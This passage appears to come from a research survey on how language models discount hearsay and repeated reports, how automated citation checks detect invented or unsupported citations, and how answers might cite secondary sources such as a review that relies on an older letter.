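These values add on a logarithmic scale, where each unit multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for all three reports in the middle rows, so it is a fair approximation even though the reports are yes-or-no.

A model that counts each source once uses two of the six reports and answers 78% in every row. This is correct for verbatim copies but 20 points too low in the top row, where the model ignores four good reports. A model that counts all six reports as independent answers 98% in every row, which is 20 points too high for verbatim copies.

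Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 of these puzzles to four commercial models, with all the probabilities stated in the prompt. They scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect. With the instruction, both followed the rule exactly, and their average squared error at a dependence of 0 rose to 0.044, a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. Their error did not rise at a dependence of 1, where the rule is correct.

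Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, and treated three verbatim copies as worth 2.9 reports. The instruction made it less accurate at dependences of 0 and 0.3 and more accurate at 0.6 and 1, where its error almost disappeared. It followed the rule about equally well at both ends of the dependence range, so whether the instruction helped depended on how wrong the model had been without it and how well the rule suited the evidence.

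GPT-6 Luna, the fourth model, often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability. The instruction helped it at a dependence of 0, where the rule performs worst, and made no clear difference at the other levels. Luna rarely followed the rule. At a dependence of 0, its answer matched the rule's in 165 of 744 puzzles, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability. Without the instruction, Luna used almost none of the evidence, and the instruction apparently got it to use a little more.

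Opus and Sol, the stronger models, had reasoning turned on, while Haiku and Luna had it turned off. This setting may explain as much as model strength does why Haiku and Luna needed the instruction and Opus and Sol didn't. Opus and Sol also had every number they needed for the calculation. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words and withheld the error rates, the two models matched the full-information answer in 319 and 435 of 998 puzzles, down from all 998. That test was closer to the situation of a system reading the news, though the models could not have known the full-information answer exactly.

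The researchers also tried a gentler note, telling the model that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid giving them too much or too little weight. This note hardly ever did harm. Its largest increase in average squared error was 0.0002, compared with 0.044 for the stricter instruction. But its benefits were also small, and for Haiku the stricter instruction worked much better on copies.

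Shao and colleagues recommend that developers test the instruction on their own system before adopting it. A developer can run the system with and without the instruction on questions with known answers, and compare how far the stated probabilities are from the truth. The test doesn't require estimating how dependent the reports are, but its questions need the same mix of copies and partly dependent reports that the system will receive in use.

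## Do language models discount what is only reported?

Language models usually change their answers a little less when a prompt attributes a claim to someone than when it states the claim directly. It is much harder to tell whether the size of the change is right.

Suppose a neighbor says the water is off. A careful listener notices that this is only a report, considers whether the neighbor would know, and ends up less certain than if she had tried the tap herself. A model could do any one of these without the others. It might write "according to a neighbor" and still treat the claim as certain, or rate the neighbor as unreliable when asked and then ignore the rating.

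### Learned or only heard

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, changed only the words that introduce a new fact. Each of the 240 test items has a scene, a statement about it, a sentence that makes the statement more likely, and one that makes it less likely. In Jhang's example, the ground on a street is wet and people carry umbrellas, which suggests rain. Learning that a water-splashing festival is going on nearby makes rain less likely.

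Models gave a probability for each statement with and without the extra sentence, in separate conversations. The prompt introduced the sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang's measure of movement equals half the gap between the probability after the strengthening sentence and the probability after the weakening one. If a model answers 80% after the first and 40% after the second, its movement is 20 points.

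The table shows seven of the 15 configurations. A configuration is a model run in a particular way, and the 15 cover 13 models.

| Configuration | Movement when stated | Reduction when reported | Reduction as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 7.1 | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 | 14% |
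| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | −0.6 | −3% |

Movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller under the reported wording in 13 configurations. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, the difference could be due to chance. So most of these models respond to whether a claim is presented as a report.

The reported wording also made more answers move the wrong way in all seven configurations that Jhang ran locally or through command-line tools. The rate rose from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2, a small open model, and from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang concludes that reporting changes the direction of movement as well as its size. Some of the extra reversals may be noise, because random variation between conversations can reverse a small movement more easily than a large one.

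Jhang suggests two explanations. In conversation, "someone said" often implies that the speaker has doubts. The model may also be reasoning about why somebody would say it. One item describes two college football players in a game, and Gemma 4 26B gave the item's statement an 80% chance. When the prompt stated as fact that the players were all ten years old, the answer fell to 0%. When the prompt only reported that someone had said so, the answer rose to 100%. If the model had simply dismissed the absurd rumor, which would be sensible, its answer would have stayed near 80%.

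Models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with evidence. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 18 open models false claims in 19 styles. Claims credited to an authority such as the World Factbook were among the most persuasive, and claims about what somebody believes ("My brother believes the capital of France is London") were among the least. That ordering looks reasonable, but the tone people use with small children was also unusually persuasive, even though it is not evidence. So if a model shifts less toward a claim introduced with "someone said", this shows that it reacts to the phrase, but not that it has weighed the report.

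### How large should the discount be?

Jhang can't say whether the models discounted reports too much or too little. The dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, and Jhang has no human probabilities for the same items. The right discount also depends on how trustworthy the speaker is.

Suppose a statement has a 50% chance of being true. Learning that a piece of news is true would raise this to 80%, and learning that it is false would lower it to 20%. The news also has a 50% chance of being true. If a report makes the news 95% likely, the statement's probability should rise to 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77%. This is a rise of 27 points instead of 30, or 10% smaller. If the report makes the news only 60% likely, the probability should rise to 56%, a rise of 6 points, or 80% smaller.

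In this example, a report produces 2q − 1 times the full movement, where q is the probability of the news after the report. The reductions of 5% to 37% in the table would fit values of q from 97% down to 82%. That range is plausible for casual remarks about everyday scenes but too high for gossip. This calculation is only a rough guide, since few real items will have the same starting point as the example.

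The comparison is also uneven because "Here is something else you learned" presents the sentence as true, while "Someone said that" attributes it to an unnamed speaker. Jhang did not test named speakers, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether models can judge a speaker's reliability.

### Verb endings in Turkish

Turkish verb endings can suggest how a speaker knows about an event. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means that Ahmet saw Ali, and the ending, -DI, suggests that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means the same, but the ending, -mIş, suggests that the speaker heard about it or worked it out. The capitals mark sounds that change to match the verb. The rule is loose, and some linguists think -DI is simply a past tense that listeners often take to imply first-hand knowledge.

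Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". About 29% of the answers used neither of the past-tense endings -DI and -mIş. In the rest, people used -DI 67.7% of the time after trusted sources and 51.8% after less trusted ones.

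They then tested ten models on a larger set of sentences, in three formats. Each cell gives the share of -DI after trusted sources, then after less trusted ones:

| | Fill the gap | Fill the gap in the past tense | Choose between two verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67.7% / 51.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.5% / 88.9% | 97.9% / 84.5% | 78.9% / 66.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B (Turkish version) | 98.8% / 91.9% | 100% / 97.8% | 60.0% / 44.0% |
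| Qwen3-32B | 94.7% / 89.0% | 88.9% / 92.1% | 81.0% / 77.0% |
| Orbita | 67.5% / 81.5% | 76.0% / 57.9% | 91.0% / 84.0% |

The evidence for a real effect is strongest for Gemma-3-27B. Its most convincing result is in the middle column, where each sentence counts once. In the first column, Karakaş and Şimşek counted three runs of each sentence as separate answers, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. No difference in the last column remained statistically significant after correction for the number of models tested. Orbita favored -DI for the less trusted sources in one format and for the trusted ones in the others.

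Both the municipality and the neighbor are reporting, so this experiment tests whether models respond to how trustworthy the reporter is, not whether they detect a report. Most responded weakly or not at all. Gemma-3-27B distinguished the sources but seldom used -mIş, the ending for reports. When it filled the gap freely, it chose -mIş for 11% of the less trusted sources, while people chose it for 48%. The choice of ending also isn't a numerical measure, so it can't show whether belief changed by a sensible amount. None of the models was large by 2026 standards, and several often failed to produce a usable verb.

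### Reliable news sites and popular ones

Telling a good news site from a bad one is harder than telling a city government from a neighbor. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. They then told the model that a named news site gave an answer, which they set to the true value or to a third, half, twice or three times that value. The 132 sites were real, and each had a reliability score that combined several organizations' ratings.

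Across about 670,000 trials, the size of the change in a model's answer was almost uncorrelated with the site's reliability (0.03) and its popularity (0.07). When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared sites on the same question with the same size of error, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. This comparison avoids pooling questions whose answers differ enormously in size, which could have hidden a real effect in the correlations.

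The models could judge the sites better than this suggests. When the prompt told them to rate the site first, their ratings correlated with the outside scores at 0.41. The change in their answers then correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they relied partly on those ratings. The 0.46 may overstate how much they did, because a model that has already seen the claim could give a low rating to a site whose answer it is about to reject.

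Newer models were not clearly better at this. GPT-5 had a lower correlation with reliability than GPT-4o (0.03 against 0.06), although it kept more of its correct answers when a site contradicted them (92% against 87%). When another prompt instructed models to combine old and new evidence in proportion to the source's reliability, they distinguished more between sites, but they also changed their answers too much and abandoned more correct ones.

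The prompt only claimed that a site had said something, so Ashkinaze and colleagues also considered whether the models were discounting hearsay. They told two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, that a web search had verified that the site said it. The site's reliability still made no measurable difference. Discounting hearsay therefore doesn't explain the result for those two models, but the test doesn't show whether their answers shifted more overall once the attribution was verified.

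Trusting the more reliable sites would not have produced more correct answers in this experiment, because the researchers assigned true and false values without regard to reliability. The test checks whether models trust reliable sources more, a habit that should help elsewhere. Users seem to want this, since 96% of 144 American chatbot users agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

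### When the track record is in the prompt

Models do better when they don't have to remember who is reliable. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log of river forecasts in a fictional village. One villager was right in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. All six gave a new forecast 15.5 to 41.1 points more credence when it came from the better forecaster.

If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a forecast is right equals the forecaster's accuracy. The gap should therefore be about 40 points (90% minus 50%), or 36 after allowing for the short track record. The gaps for Qwen3.5-27B (41.1 points) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (37.8) were close to this, while those for GPT-5 (19.3) and Llama-3.3-70B (15.5) were about half as large.

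Guan then had the villagers explain events with hidden causes, such as a fever that one of them blamed on conditions in the goat pens. Five models still gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credence, but this advantage almost disappeared when the explanation involved spirits. Forecasting a river well is weak evidence of knowing about fevers, so the models may have trusted the forecaster on too many subjects. Hearsay law recognizes a similar limit, since a patient's reason to describe his injury accurately does not apply to the color of the traffic light.

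### A weak source that repeats itself

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. They credited the tables to invented sources and measured how far this shifted each model's choice. Every model favored a table with a source over one marked "No source available", so naming a source can make a claim more credible to a model. Jhang's "someone said" named nobody, and it moved most models less than a plain statement of fact did.

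Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The preference for institutions fits the weak results on news sites, because a name such as "Civil Registry" shows the kind of source, while a news site's name seldom shows how reliable it is.

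A little repetition reversed the preference. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and measured the average shift away from the original preference:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30 points |
| Two users, with a table each | 34 points |
| Two users named above one table | 6 points |

A second user might be some evidence, but naming one without repeating the table had little effect. Most of the shift came from the repeated text. Llama 3.2 (3B) made this mistake too, although in the tests of copied news it accepted no claims when all three copies came from one outlet. The two tests require different kinds of answer, so how a model handles repetition in one format poorly predicts how it will in another.

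Models' stated judgments of credibility can also differ from their behavior. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' earlier behavior in 38 of 195 comparisons. When two tables without sources disagreed, the sensible response was that the question had no answer, but seven of the 13 models assigned that option less than 3% of the probability when it was offered.

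Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer the same way with and without a repeated table, and told it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, even though the training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources. In this experiment, deleting the duplicate table would have worked as well, but copies on the web are seldom identical.

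## What can citation checks detect, and what do they miss?

Readers can check a citation, but they can't see how much weight the model gave to the retrieved report. Automated checks are good at detecting sources that don't exist and fairly good at detecting sources that don't support the claim. They are worse at showing whether the system took the claim from the source it cites, and common checks don't test whether the claim originated there.

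### Does the source exist?

An existence check requests the cited web address and records whether a page comes back. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the results of this check on ten commercial systems' answers to research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed to load, depending on the system.

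Real pages go offline, so a dead link isn't necessarily an invented one. Rao and colleagues looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had never saved a copy. By this test, 3% to 13% of all the addresses were invented. Google's deep research system had the highest rate, with 13.3% invented and 18.5% dead. OpenAI's had 10.1% dead but only 3.5% invented, which suggests most of its dead links came from real but outdated search results.

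Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can make them too high. If the archive never saved a real page, the test counts the page as invented once it goes offline. Temporary failures can distort the count much more. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) tested AI agents on unsolved medical questions. The first existence check counted papers as missing when an overloaded database refused requests, which inflated the apparent number of invented citations more than tenfold. After the correction, only 0.7% of 4,863 citations were invented.

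Dead links are also the easiest citation fault to repair. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing addresses and let them revise their answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. GPT-5.1's fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

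An existence check can't detect a second-hand citation to a real source. A hospital's trial report exists whether or not the system read it.

### Does the source support the claim?

Most support checks derive from a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues published in 2023. As *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) defines it, a sentence meets this standard if it can be inferred from its cited sources taken together. The ALCE benchmark (Tianyu Gao and colleagues, 2023) turned the standard into two scores.

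*Citation recall* is the share of sentences that meet the standard. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help a sentence meet it. A citation doesn't count toward precision if its sentence fails the standard. It also doesn't count if its source doesn't support the sentence on its own and the other cited sources support the sentence without it.

Suppose a search returns four passages. Passage 1 is a newspaper article saying that a drug cut relapses by a third. Passage 2 gives the number of patients in the trial, passage 3 gives the number of sites, and passage 4 discusses the drug's price. The model writes three sentences:

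| Sentence | Cited passages | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug cut relapses by a third. | 1, 4 | Yes, by 1 | 1 |
| The trial had 400 patients at two sites. | 2, 3 | Yes, by 2 and 3 together | 2, 3 |
| The drug is safe for children. | 1 | No | None |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Passages 2 and 3 both count because removing either would take away part of the sentence's support.

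The newspaper citation for the relapse figure gets full credit, although the newspaper was only repeating the hospital's finding. Neither score penalizes an answer for citing an intermediary instead of the original source.

### Current support rates

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports. They fetched each cited page and used a language model to judge whether it was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and 81% to 96% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims only 39% to 77% of the time. Relevance is therefore a weak check, since a page can be about the right subject without containing the fact.

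The method may have somewhat understated how well the citations supported the text. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that it may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures.

Citation support fell as models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the support rate dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, which is plausible, but a model that has searched more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

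A correct claim can have a citation that doesn't support it. One of Jeong's medical agents reported that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and named the right trial in its text, but the identifier it gave belonged to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. Overall, 15.9% of the citations to real papers gave the claim no support.

That figure depends heavily on how one treats partial support. Jeong's results table puts full support at 37.4% and partial support at 46.7%, so counting partial support as failure would raise the failure rate to 62.6%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the partial share as 28.1%.)

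Two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, report very different rates of unsupported claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that nearly one in nine claims lacked support. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 overviews on medical questions and found no support for 52.9% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Medical questions may be harder, but a gap this large probably also reflects how each study defined a claim and judged support. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much of the gap comes from these differences in method.

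*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared every statement in an answer with every source the answer listed, whether or not the statement cited that source. This can reveal listed sources that support a statement but aren't cited for it. Citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement, ranged from 40% to 80% across systems.

The table puts these results together. The rows differ in their questions, systems and judges, so they don't rank the products.

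| Study | What it tested | Share without support |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Claims in AI Overviews | About 11% |
| Jeong | Citations to real papers by three open models | 15.9% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations by AI search and research systems | 20–60% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations by 11 commercial models | 23–61% |
| *Does the Citation Matter?* | Cited statements in medical AI Overviews | 52.9% |

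### Replacing a supporting source with a better one

A source can support a claim and still be a poor choice. In CiteEval's example, an answer about Newton's first law cites a science-fiction film script for the concept of inertia. If the script explains inertia correctly, the citation gets a full recall score, even if the search also returned a physics book.

Xu and colleagues therefore showed the judge every passage the search had returned, not just the cited ones. The judge can delete a citation as misleading, substandard or redundant. It can also add one to supply missing evidence, give more detail or improve credibility. It then rates the sentence's citations from 1 to 5, based on how much they needed changing. When human annotators did the same, 6.7% of their decisions about citations were to add a more credible source.

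The automated ratings had a correlation of 0.731 with human ratings of the same sentences, compared with 0.409 for the older recall score. A recall score based on GPT-4o reached 0.607, so some of the improvement came from using a stronger model as the judge.

This method can catch an answer that cites only the newspaper, but only if the search also returned the hospital's trial, because the judge can't add passages that weren't retrieved.

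Replacing the citation can also hide the intermediary. If the model wrote its sentence from the newspaper and the judge cites the trial instead, CiteEval would rate the change as an improvement.

### Did the source supply the claim?

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalized citations in Command-R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. As in Khan and Bhuyan's test, they took a short phrase from an answer, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again.

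One question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. After the phrase "Carl Weathers" was added to an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model again answered Carl Weathers, but now it cited the Nixon article along with its two original sources.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random article | 12% (116 of 936) |
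| A relevant article it had not cited before | 57% (273 of 476) |
| An article it had cited for something else | 55% (290 of 525) |

The paper overstates this result when it says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. The 57% is how often the model cited an altered document, not how often an ordinary citation was unfaithful. In the *Rocky* example, the model also kept its original citations, and the experiment doesn't show whether it had used those sources.

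The 12% figure for random articles is the clearest evidence that the model sometimes cites a document because the words match. Even a careful reader might take a relevant article that ends with the right name as real evidence.

Wallat and colleagues also gave the model only the altered document, to see whether that was enough to produce the answer. The model reproduced the phrase in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with 30% to about 40% when they gave it documents it had originally cited. The altered documents were therefore usually not enough, but the low rate for the original sources shows how much the model's answers varied between runs.

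### Removing a source

A more direct test is to delete the cited source from the prompt and ask the question again. Suppose an answer cites a newspaper article for the claim that a drug cut relapses by a third. If the figure disappears from the new answer, the article probably supplied it, but if it stays, the model could produce it without the article.

One comparison isn't enough, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, regenerated the answers to 30 sets of saved searches and found that 15% of the decisions about whether to cite a source changed. If a citation disappears in a single run, the cause might be only this random variation.

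The tester can avoid this problem by keeping the original sentence and calculating how probable the model finds it with and without the source:

influence = (log P(sentence with the source) − log P(sentence without it)) / number of tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. For a 20-token sentence, an influence of 0.1 means that removing the source makes the sentence about 7.4 times (e^2) less probable.

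In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this calculation to test models' own citations. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, to answer questions about documents, audio clips and videos, and to cite the parts it used. They then replaced the cited parts with blank text, silence or black frames. For comparison, they replaced the same number of parts chosen by OmniTrace, their method for estimating which parts influenced an answer.

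The model often cited material that mattered less to its answer than other material it left uncited. For audio, hiding the parts that OmniTrace chose reduced the answer's probability 3.1 times as much as hiding the parts the model cited, measured on a logarithmic scale after subtracting the effect of hiding random parts. The ratio was 1.7 for documents, and there was no difference for video.

The citations still contained some information, since hiding the cited document passages did more damage than hiding random ones. For individual sentences about documents, the average effect was 0.349 for cited passages, slightly less than the 0.376 for the passages OmniTrace chose. With another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, the cited passages and video seconds mattered more than the ones OmniTrace chose. So it isn't generally true that a model's citations fail to show what it used.

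Some of the audio citations were clearly unreliable. Of the 120 answers that cited a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions. Asking for citations also lowered the model's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

These tests require many extra runs of the model. Removing one part at a time took 16 extra runs for a question with 15 document passages and about 41 for a video question. A report with 100 sources would need about 100 extra runs, and testing every pair of sources would need 4,950 more.

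OmniTrace avoids the extra runs by adding up the model's attention, the numerical weight it gives to each part of the input while writing. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, this achieved 77% to 96% of the effect of removing one part at a time. But on document questions with MiniCPM-o, it achieved only about a quarter of that effect until Yan and colleagues trained the method on results from removal tests. It also needs the model's attention weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a commercial model available only through an API.

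### When two sources say the same thing

Removing one source at a time fails when another retrieved source contains the same fact. Suppose a prompt includes two newspaper articles with the same relapse figure, and the model states the figure with these probabilities:

| Articles in the prompt | Probability that the model states the figure |
|---|---|
| Both | 90% |
| Only the first | 90% |
| Only the second | 90% |
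| Neither | 10% |

Removing either article changes nothing, so each appears to have no influence. Together they raise the probability by 80 percentage points.

A tester can remove random combinations of sources and average the results. Each article then gets credit for 40 points, the average of the 0 points it adds when the other is present and the 80 it adds when the other is absent. The tester learns that the articles mattered but not which one supplied the figure. If the tester already knows the articles are copies, removing them together is simpler.

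Sources often overlap. In 129 sets of searches, Selvam and Ghosh found at least 1,894 pairs of documents that supported the same required fact, even after excluding duplicates and syndicated copies. Yan and colleagues saw a similar problem with video, where hiding a few seconds had little effect because the neighboring seconds showed much the same thing.

When two documents support the same fact, formatting can affect which one is cited. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of documents and prepared two versions of one document in each pair, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. The version with headings and lists averaged 0.50 more citations per answer, while the other document in the pair lost almost none. The wording also changed slightly, so the layout may not explain the whole effect. Both versions contained the same facts, so checking whether a cited document supports the claim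 would not detect this effect.

If the model learned the relapse figure in training, it may repeat the figure even after the tester removes every article. This shows that the model could answer without the articles, but not whether it used them the first time.

### The checks applied to the Damasio citation

In the Damasio case, Alicia took a claim about courage from its own synthesis but credited a note on Damasio that its search had not returned. The table applies each check to that citation and to two hypothetical variations, one where the unread note happens to contain the claim and one where the answer cites only the synthesis.

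| Check | Actual citation | Unread note contains the claim | Only the synthesis cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It is relevant | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| It supports the claim | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No retrieved source is better | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The search returned it | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Removing it changes the answer | Fail | Fail | Probably pass |

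The actual note passes the relevance check because it discusses Damasio and feeling, although a strict judge might fail it for not mentioning courage. CiteEval rates only citations to retrieved documents, so the fourth row extends its rule to a case it wasn't designed for. The note fails the removal test because it was never in the prompt. Nobody has removed the synthesis and rerun the question, so the last cell is a prediction.

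If the unread note had contained the claim, the citation would have passed every check of the source's content. Two of the relayed citations in Alicia's tests were fully supported by a note the search had not returned.

The easiest check in such cases is to compare the citation with the log of retrieved documents. This needs no judge and no extra model runs, but a reader who sees only the answer can't do it. Even a match isn't conclusive, because a model can retrieve a document and still take the claim from another one.

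The problem in the last column is harder to detect. An answer that cites only the synthesis would probably pass every check, but the reader wouldn't learn that the synthesis credits the idea to Damasio. To catch this, a checker would have to read the cited document, notice that it credits someone else, and follow that reference.

### How reliable are automated judges?

Most of the support rates above depend on a language model's judgment. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared their judge with human annotators on 100 support decisions and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate agreement. They then used the judge for about 80,000 decisions.

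Two automated judges can agree with each other more than either agrees with people. Jeong had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge the medical citations again. The two models' agreement on a sample was 0.755, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with people was only 0.29 and 0.51 in a preliminary check. The people weren't medical experts, so the models may have been right in some disputed cases, but the models may also make the same mistakes as each other.

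The second judge also put the share of unsupportive citations at 10.6% instead of 15.9%. A simple formula shows how errors can shift such a figure. If p is the true share of unsupported citations, m is the share of these that the judge misses, and f is the share of good citations that it wrongly flags, then:

reported share = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

With p = 10%, m = 20% and f = 10%, the judge flags 17% of citations as bad, and more than half of those are good. False alarms matter so much because there are nine good citations for every bad one.

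The formula also works backward. If the judge reports 15.9% and misses 20% of bad citations, these are the true shares for different false-alarm rates:

| Good citations wrongly flagged | True share unsupported |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% |
| 10% | 8.4% |
| 15% | 1.4% |

Medical experts have not yet measured these error rates for Jeong's judge, so the 15.9% is a rough estimate. The ranking of the three models is more reliable. Both judges rated GLM-5.1 the worst, even though GLM-5.1 was one of the judges.

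Some errors happen before the judge checks a claim. About 11% of the claims Jeong's software originally extracted were only fragments of references, and the judge marked these as unsupported because there was no claim to support. The judge also read only titles and abstracts, so it could miss support elsewhere in a paper. But when it read the full text of 149 cited papers, the failure rate was 16.1%, so relying on abstracts probably wasn't the main problem.

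### Does any audit cover the whole path?

AI researchers often release material that is easy to inspect but not enough to verify a result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) found that 83% of the 24 research systems it examined had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. There may similarly be no benchmark that audits the whole path from a claim to the reliability of its source.

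That is nearly true of the benchmarks described here, but it depends on what "the whole path" means. Onweller and colleagues describe their method as end-to-end, but it stops once the judge has compared the claim with the cited page, so a page on a careless website would get full marks if it contained the right sentence. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also use the term "end-to-end", and their support check has the same limit.

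CiteEval's judge considers credibility as well as support, but only by comparing the passages that the search returned. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* assesses both the quality of the sources and their support for the claims. It concludes that the overviews cite credible sources, but that about one claim in nine lacks support. It is an audit of one product rather than a benchmark for comparing systems, but it shows that researchers can measure both source quality and support.

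None of these methods covers the part of the path from the cited source back to where the claim came from. An answer can accurately cite a credible newspaper for a claim whose evidence is a hospital trial with twelve patients. Rating the newspaper's reliability doesn't reveal the size of the trial.

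## How should an answer record and state where a claim came from?

An answer should name the document the system read and, if that document credits the claim to someone else, the original source as well. The system should also keep a fuller record of the citation chain for readers and auditors to open. For important claims, the system should open the original source before citing it.

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether opioid painkillers are addictive. The search returns a 2001 review article on chronic pain by Hale, an invented author. Hale writes, "Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids (Porter and Jick, 1980)." The cited letter is real, but it was about hospital inpatients, a detail most later authors left out. The system has read Hale's review but not the letter.

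### Three citation policies

| Policy | Sentence the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Cite what the system read | Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids (Hale, 2001). |
| Cite the origin | Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids (Porter and Jick, 1980). |
| Cite both | Addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids (Porter and Jick, 1980, as cited in Hale, 2001). |

The best argument for citing Hale is that the system can always do so honestly, because it retrieved the review and a reader who follows the link will find the sentence there. Hale is also the right person to challenge about the wording. But the citation doesn't show the reader that Hale relied on the 1980 letter, and if the answer also cites a second review that relies on the same letter, the two reviews look like separate evidence.

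The best argument for citing Porter and Jick is that the evidence is in their letter. A reader who wants to know whether the claim is true needs to see it, and five sentences are enough to reveal the hospital condition. They also did the counting, so they deserve the credit. This policy works well if the system opens the letter first, because it can then correct the claim:

> Addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction (Porter and Jick, 1980).

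If the system doesn't open the letter, it credits Porter and Jick with a broader claim than they made. A reader who checks will notice the mismatch but won't learn that it came from Hale.

Citing both sources shows which one supplied the evidence and which supplied the wording, and the system doesn't have to read anything more. But it makes the sentence longer and covers only the two sources available to the system. If Hale copied the reference from a textbook, the answer won't mention the textbook.

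The policies compare as follows when the system has not opened the letter:

| Purpose | Hale only | Letter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Reader can confirm that Hale wrote it | Reader can see whether the evidence supports it | Reader can do either |
| Credit | Hale gets credit for the count | Porter and Jick get credit for Hale's wording | Each gets credit for their own part |
| Tracing | Stops at Hale | Skips Hale | Shows both |

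An answer could also credit Porter and Jick without naming them. Silvello describes *transitive credit*, in which part of the credit a work receives goes to the works it used. If the letter were assigned 90% of the credit Hale's article receives for this claim, Porter and Jick would get that share even from an answer that cited only Hale. But someone would have to choose the percentage, and existing methods work only inside databases that already track where their contents came from.

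### What existing style rules require

Students and scholars have long had rules for this problem. Los Angeles Harbor College Library's *Works Quoted in Another Source (Secondary Source)* gives the rule from American Psychological Association (APA) style, which many universities use. Writers should find the primary source, read it and cite it directly if possible, and cite a secondary source only sparingly, for instance when the original is out of print, unavailable or in a language they don't understand.

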